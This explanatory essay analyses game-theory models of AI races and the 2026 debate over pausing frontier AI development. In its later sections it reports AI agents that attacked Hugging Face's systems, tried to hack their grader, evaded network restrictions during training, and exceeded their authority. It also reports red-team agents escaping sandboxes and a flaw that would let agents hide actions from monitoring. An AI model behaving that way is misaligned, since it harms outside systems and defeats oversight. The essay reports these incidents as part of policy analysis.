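Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates the point at which one game becomes the other. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

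In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state races and wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of escaping control and ruining both sides. A state that pauses removes this risk from its own system but is less likely to win. The benefit of winning safely is 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is $C$ in the same units.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and technological uncertainty is low. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, and its expected payoff is roughly

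$$0.82\,(0.85 - 0.15C).$$

This falls below 0.5 once $C$ exceeds about 1.6. Below that threshold, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. If technological uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 under the formulas.

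Human extinction would presumably be more than nine times as bad for a state as winning the race would be good, so on these figures it is rational for a state to pause even if its rival does not. That conclusion depends heavily on how the model is set up. A developer in the model gains speed only by giving up safety, so a leader who thinks the country can move fast at little risk would reject the premise. A state that pauses against an equal rival also wins 18 percent of the time, which is high for what the paper calls a moratorium.

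The model is more informative about unequal rivals. Take a leader who would win nine times in ten if both sides made the same choice. By the paper's formulas, this leader should pause whatever the rival does once $C$ reaches about 1, while the laggard keeps racing until $C$ reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, the result that opponents of a unilateral pause fear. But the leader's chance of winning falls only from 90 to 67 percent, and the leader is better off accepting that loss than risking a catastrophe.

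*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to a much darker conclusion. In ordinary investment theory, a firm has more reason to wait when a mistake would be more expensive. In this paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence, the players race however large the catastrophe is. The test for rival advantage can give the same answer. If a pause is certain to hand over the lead, so that $d = 1$, and the rival's system would be just as dangerous, so that $r_v = r$, the condition for pausing becomes

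$$rL > rL + V,$$

which is false for every value of $L$ if the rival's victory does any further harm. A warning that the technology is dangerous in anyone's hands is therefore a poor reason to stop alone if the rival is sure to build it anyway. But the conclusion depends on that certainty. If the pause might lead the rival to slow down, or gives researchers time to find safety methods that the rival would adopt, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

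RAND researchers have also studied how risk affects the game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows for returns on investment before the race ends and for differing beliefs about costs and timing, according to Roussel and colleagues. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

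In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states face a prisoner's dilemma only if a catastrophe would be less than about twice as bad as victory would be good. Someone who calls AI a prisoner's dilemma is therefore usually also making a claim about how bad the catastrophe would be. A leader who believes a warning of extinction and still cites the prisoner's dilemma needs another reason to carry on, such as near certainty that the rival will not stop.

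### Cutting corners to win

Developers can also carry on while taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of this literature builds on. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its chosen safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to $V = L$ in the test for rival advantage.

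If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has the same chance of winning. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause disaster if it does. These effects balance at a safety level of $\mu/(en)$. If that figure is 1 or more, teams choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster for $\mu = 1.5$, calculated from the paper's formulas.

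| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, lower enmity always helps and more teams usually make things worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar finding, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

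More surprisingly, information can do harm, because it gives teams reasons to be less safe that they would not have without it. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

But information can also make a race safer, because states that learn they are far apart in strength may compete less. States that learn they are close may instead drastically reduce safety. The first effect can be larger, making it safer for states to know each other's strength than for each to know only its own, unless a small lead in performance nearly decides who wins. Estimates of the gap between the United States and China could therefore affect how careful both sides are, as well as inform a decision to pause.

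Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, find that whether a leader makes the world safer by staying well ahead depends on the laggard. In their model, two states gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster for both states, which is always worse than losing.

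The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance of winning. In that case, the risk rises if the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can compete just as well with a safer version. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

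This result complicates the case against a pause. A leader who stops may let a hostile rival catch up. Whether that is more dangerous than leaving the rival desperate and slightly behind depends on how capable the rival already is. The researchers caution against reading the result as advice to help the weaker side catch up, and think that reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better.

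They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version when the chance of disaster per deployment is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy a version they had been holding back. For an AI pause, $r'$ may likewise fall less than the technical progress alone would imply, because developers may respond to safer methods by training and releasing more dangerous systems.

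### Seeing a rival slow down

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes one choice and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other do it. A safety threshold, roughly what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate $g$, slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing along the threshold.

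The result depends on the hazard $\lambda$, a single rate that summarizes the danger of racing from the threshold. It also depends on $\alpha$, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and $\beta$, the lower rate at which its rival's progress reduces them.

If the hazard $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, and lasting pacing is not an equilibrium of the kind that depends only on the firms' current positions. This threshold is the profit growth that the firms give up if both pace. Below it, both firms are better off if both race than if both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The rest of society may still want them to slow down, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits as harm from a disaster.

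If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing no longer is. This cutoff is the higher of the two because a firm that slows down alone loses its own growth while its rival keeps advancing. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

In one worked example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A firm slightly ahead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then pace too, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The leader therefore keeps racing in that case, although slowing down would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5 percent.

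An AI company may use a stronger system internally than any it has released, so its rivals cannot see everything it is doing. If progress becomes visible only after a delay, a firm that pretends to pace can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing can then continue only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to let an outside evaluator track their internal systems.

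This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information made the race more dangerous. In that model, though, developers learn how strong their rivals are and then choose only once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond to each other, visibility also makes cheating less profitable.

However, visibility can also make firms less willing to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, slow detection can produce an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection removes that equilibrium. But if each firm suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops, faster detection also means that a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, some extra transparency can therefore prevent an early stop,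 because neither firm wants to go first. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Both papers assume that the firms agree on how large the risk is. In practice, a firm that believes a warning may face a rival that does not, and the rival will race because it thinks the risk is small. The rival's disbelief may then justify the first firm's fear of losing the lead. In that case, persuading the rival that the warning is true may do more good than any agreement.

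### When racing is the provocation

Some writers argue that continuing to develop AI could provoke a rival, because a state that expects another to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act before that happens. If so, fear of provocation is a reason to pause development.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction, in which each side's ability to destroy the other was supposed to prevent nuclear war. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack, so a state that threatens to sabotage a project it considers destabilizing gives its rival a reason not to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and that careful management could prevent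 escalation.

The test for rival advantage can include this danger. Let $w$ be the added chance that continuing provokes an attack and $K$ the harm it would do. The limit on $d$ becomes

$$d < \frac{(r-r') + wK/L}{(r_v-r') + V/L}.$$

In the top row of the earlier table, a 2 percent chance of an attack half as bad as a catastrophe would raise the limit from about 8 percent to 10 percent. The risk of provocation would decide the question by itself only if an attack were much more likely or the resulting war much worse.

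A serious objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is that the threat may not be believable. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Here it would have to launch a preventive attack on a project that had not yet harmed anyone. Israel did this at Osirak, but governments that fear being seen as the aggressor often hold back, as Meir did with much better evidence of imminent danger. The state would also have to notice the project in time, do lasting damage and avoid a wider war. The timing is hard to judge when progress inside the project is hidden, and the threat could make projects more secretive.

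In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But a rival that shares those beliefs would see an American lead as a threat to its survival, so a race would raise the risk of a great-power war. They argue that it would also raise the risks of losing control of the systems and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and that cooperation is achievable.

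This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the winner takes everything, since they can hardly expect China to do nothing. It is weaker against someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage. That person has less reason to race but also less reason to fear a Chinese attack. A government that expects a decisive advantage might also think it could keep control of its own systems and win before its rival reacted. It would then prefer to race even if the rival paused, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Even in a stag hunt, each side needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

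Racing can also provoke a rival without leading to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which rejects the prisoner's dilemma account, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This is the security dilemma applied to research, so some of the pressure from rivals that an American company cites as a reason to continue may be a response to American companies' own racing. But the rival may already have decided to race for its own reasons, in which case restraint would not slow it down.

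## What governments and AI companies say about slowing down

In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies and the US government began to argue publicly about rival advantage. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the industry to slow down. The next day, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins," A News reported.

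Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. He and Trump disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, and therefore about how much of the American lead is worth risking.

### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors, which Amodei says had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions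 of dollars.

The incident is well documented, but the forecast is Amodei's own extrapolation, and he calls it a worry. A reader could accept his account of July and still doubt that a later swarm will control the internet within a year.

He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn more from them. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, but he does not estimate by how much.

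The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

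Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei calls the whole plan "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training.

He combines this with measures to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorized distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The plan depends on such measures because the American lead is small. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could not spend an extra year or two on safety with that lead unless China slowed down too, whether by choice or not.

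### How Amodei's view of the China argument changed

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei agreed with an argument made by opponents of AI legislation, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He called the argument "absolutely correct." He wanted export controls to widen the American lead so that the country could use part of it for safety. With a two-year lead, it might spend six months making its systems safe. If the two countries were level, he saw no good options, because the United States would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination.

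He thought competition among American companies was easier to manage. A single law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI, so each knows the others must comply. Nobody can pass such a law for the United States and China. He was fairly skeptical about cooperation between them, but he thought a treaty that made things even 10 percent safer would be worth having.

The arguments that AI is dangerous worried Amodei, but he also said they were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause. He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to produce better evidence. His two reasons for carrying on in 2025 were connected. He demanded very strong proof because a pause would require such a large sacrifice, as leaders do when acting on a warning would mean mobilizing.

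Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the case for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American companies will feel more pressure to release models without prudent precautions, and governments may avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. It estimated the American lead at the time to be several months or more, so the six months that Amodei had suggested spending on safety might have used up most of it.

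The paper also gives evidence that Chinese companies are more careless, which is a premise of the stronger version of the rival-advantage argument. In 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. A US government testing center found that when it used a common jailbreaking technique to get around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

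These differences are large, but they mostly concern misuse by customers. They show much less about which country is more likely to lose control of its own systems, and the incident that most alarmed Amodei happened at an American company.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would be ahead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. In the test for rival advantage, these are questions about $V$, the further harm from a rival's victory. He also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

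In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. He wrote that stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but that policy should not get ahead of the dangers already emerging. The Hugging Face incident came a month later, and by September he wanted to slow all frontier AI development. His estimate of the danger had changed, though the China argument was no weaker than before.

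Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker reports that under this proposal, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Even if each day of waiting meant losing a full day of progress, a 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

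### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies had already written the fear of rivals into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. It also included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. According to press reports at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

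OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause, which says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

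A good argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on a dangerous model protect the public less when another is already available elsewhere. But the company that released the first model may have done so because it did not believe the warnings, so its disbelief can weaken safeguards at companies that do believe them. Anthropic's condition creates a further problem because it releases the company from pausing when the race is close, which is when, by Anthropic's own account in May, companies are most tempted to skip precautions.

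### What the other companies agreed to

On the same day, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support.

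In July, before AI CEOs called for a slowdown, 1,134 AI company employees signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed.

The pledges covered only the first step, admitting evaluators, which does not by itself slow a company down. Altman could therefore match the commitment without risking OpenAI's position against Anthropic or China. Evaluators would still help a later agreement by making cheating easier to detect. But by December, the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly because they had trade secrets to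 protect.

Musk later qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him saying that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about either of Amodei's two concerns. Recursive self-improvement happens inside companies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running a model that OpenAI had not released.

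### Why the Trump administration refused

Trump gave more than one reason for rejecting a slowdown. In Ireland on 13 September, he talked about the American lead and conceded that "we can put guardrails," but said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said the robots were not going to take over the world. Garekar (2026) reports the call in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* and notes that Huang also considers the risks overblown.

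A leader who calls the danger a hoax does not believe in it and needs no argument about China to reject slowing down. Trump would therefore have little reason to slow down even if he learned that China had. Officials who rely only on the China argument might change their minds if they saw evidence that China had slowed down.

House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to that position. On 15 September, he said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. He also thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him more strongly, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

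Taken literally, Bessent's remark means that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as a catastrophe, or worse. With the illustrative numbers in the top row of the earlier table, setting $V$ equal to $L$ lowers the acceptable chance of losing the lead from about 8 percent to under 5 percent. Bessent could then accept a warning that AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and still reject nearly every slowdown.

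David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, thought the companies were attempting regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that hobble newer rivals. He wrote that he would support any company that found its unreleased models frightening enough to slow down, but told companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

| Reason for not slowing down | Who gave it in September 2026 | What might answer it |
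|---|---|---|
| China would gain | Trump, Johnson, Bessent | Proof that China is slowing too, or a larger lead |
| The danger is not real | Trump, Huang | Better evidence of the danger |
| The companies want protection from competitors | Sacks | Rules that do not favor established firms |

The administration did not always put speed first. In June 2026, it barred two leading American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because Congress had passed no law specific to AI safety. This weakens the claim that competition with China rules out any delay, although the government was acting on a specific warning that it believed, and two weeks is far less than Amodei was asking for.

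### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

A company that follows Sacks's advice and slows down alone bears the whole burden while its competitors keep going. An agreement would spread the burden, but American law restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

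An agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly could count as a limit on output. Competition normally pushes companies to offer better products sooner, and companies that agree to slow down together escape that pressure while their customers wait longer for improvements. If a court treated the agreement as a limit on output, the companies' concern for safety would probably not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers, which claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

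Holland & Knight suggests that the legal risk would depend heavily on how an agreement was worded. Companies would face less risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule. But each company could then still race, so this safer agreement would not solve the problem that made an agreement necessary. Existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

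A company can hire evaluators or slow down alone without any agreement with competitors. The government could also mediate, or waive the antitrust rules, as Amodei suggested in a footnote, or impose a slowdown on every company by law. He considers regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that would refuse to cooperate.

Critics on both left and right suspect that the companies want the antitrust waiver for reasons other than the ones they give. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse." The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would burden start-ups with rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint in November and asked who would control the regulators.

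This criticism has some force. An agreement that gives companies time for safety work also protects the leading companies from being overtaken, which would hurt customers whether or not those companies intended it. That is a reason for Congress or a regulator, rather than the companies, to set the limits. But Amodei could still be right about the risk even if Anthropic would profit from the agreement, as critics suspect.

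### How China reacted

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese commentators who saw both American positions as directed against China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved and wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries would do to the United States what it would do to them.

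Amodei's essay gives them some grounds for this. He asked the United States to slow down while tightening export controls so that China would not catch up. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that in Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. Yet Amodei wrote three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

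Chip controls could help the United States slow down alone, because they make China less likely to take the lead in the meantime. But they may also make China less willing to slow down. This is a security dilemma, since the controls protect the American lead partly by threatening China's progress. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

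In China's official response on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI. He called for open and inclusive development but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. China might have given a more informative answer if Trump or Amodei had proposed pairing American restraint with looser chip controls, but neither did.

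There were signs of interest in narrower cooperation. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that a growing number of researchers and policy experts in China are concerned about AI safety, but that this has not yet produced safety practices on a par with American ones. In 2025, Amodei had heard that earlier American delegations found little interest on the Chinese side, but he had not taken part in those talks.

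Even if China were willing to slow down, it would have to be able to prove that it had. Amodei's plan for international coordination has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. His model for the speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* puts it, a data center that is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. According to the same article, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

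### Stated reasons and real motives

Minutes record what Meir's ministers said to one another on 6 October 1973, but the sources for the 2026 dispute are so far mostly public essays, interviews and social media posts. These show which reasons people thought would persuade others, which may differ from their own reasons.

Some of the people who issued the warning had money at stake, and so did some who rejected it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf doesn't think Amodei should decide the pace, even if his concern is genuine. Huang, who dismissed the risks, sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models.

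Sacks told the companies that their wish to slow down was not "purely altruistic," because they could face enormous liability claims if their products enabled a highly damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but liability is a strong motive only if such an attack is reasonably likely, so by making the accusation he partly concedes the warning. Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Rules that would ruin the companies can hardly also be a plot to protect them from competitors.

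Actions are better evidence of intent than statements, though they can also mislead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had supported a more controlled pace. He may have been insincere, but a sincere company would do the same if it wanted to slow down only together with its competitors.

A more direct test is what each person would want if China stopped as well. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone else joined. Amodei's position is less clear. In November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China agreed to stop. Thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included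 everyone, and suspects he would not.

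## What happened when AI companies paused in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work more than once while competitors kept releasing models. These pauses are the most direct evidence so far on whether slowing down gives a rival the lead. The evidence is limited because the pauses were short and partial, and most of the details come from the companies themselves.

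A company can pause one stage of its work and continue the others. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, a model learns general abilities from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Inference is running a trained model. A company can also finish a model but not release it.

The table lists five pauses. OpenAI explained its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and gave the dates in a later post, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, adds details about both companies. The entry on GPT-6.1 Astra combines KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* with a Reuters report from September.

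| Company and date | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–August | Its models had broken into three organizations during tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, riskier reinforcement learning, non-essential training | Public products | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and tests of its coming Astra model | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and its largest planned run | Astra work that met stricter security rules | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
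| OpenAI, announced 25 September | An agent got around network restrictions during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in internal tests | The release planned for October | Existing models | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident; the company had raised its own standard | Pretraining of its next flagship model, and general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research and existing products | At least six weeks for pretraining |

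Three of the five pauses followed incidents in which a company's models had already reached or attacked outside systems. Unlike Stalin and Meir, these companies therefore did not have to decide whether to believe a forecast. They also had specific faults to fix, which made it easier to say when work could resume.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to harm that had not yet happened. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under its rules, that means a model can find and exploit severe, unknown software flaws, or attack well-defended targets, without human help. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and moved development into isolated environments. Astra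 had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI based this step on test results and outside expert assessments. But Altman said at the time that OpenAI was still working to make Astra generally available, and the rollout began less than four weeks later.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI would resume only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further by attacking it.

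The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* takes the 11 days from OpenAI's statement. That period runs from the day of the incident, when OpenAI had stopped only one run, to the end of the pause on 1 October. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so that pause may have lasted as little as six days.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the internet through badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI says it fixed these problems before it resumed. If so, even a pause of a week or two can lower the risk when a company knows what kind of fault to look for.

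Outsiders could not confirm how much safer the systems were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

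OpenAI announced the restart of training on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on public announcements, would have stayed paused during those weeks while OpenAI was training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays in seeing what a competitor is doing make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

The September incident may also have set OpenAI back by more than 11 days. 北京商报 reports that the company will not restart the affected run, even though the run's rewards already penalized such escapes. It will begin a new run with more measures to keep the model on task. The amount of work lost depends on how far the old run had got. OpenAI also said that it might pause again as its models improve.

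OpenAI made a different kind of sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because the decision kept a new product from customers. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's November decision is the closest of the five to acting on a general warning. In a passage from his second essay on pacing, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had. Anthropic therefore moved pretraining from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had occurred and that Anthropic had no credible concern that one had.

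The delay went beyond Anthropic's own policy, which reportedly no longer required a pause when the company lacked a significant lead. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead by about half.

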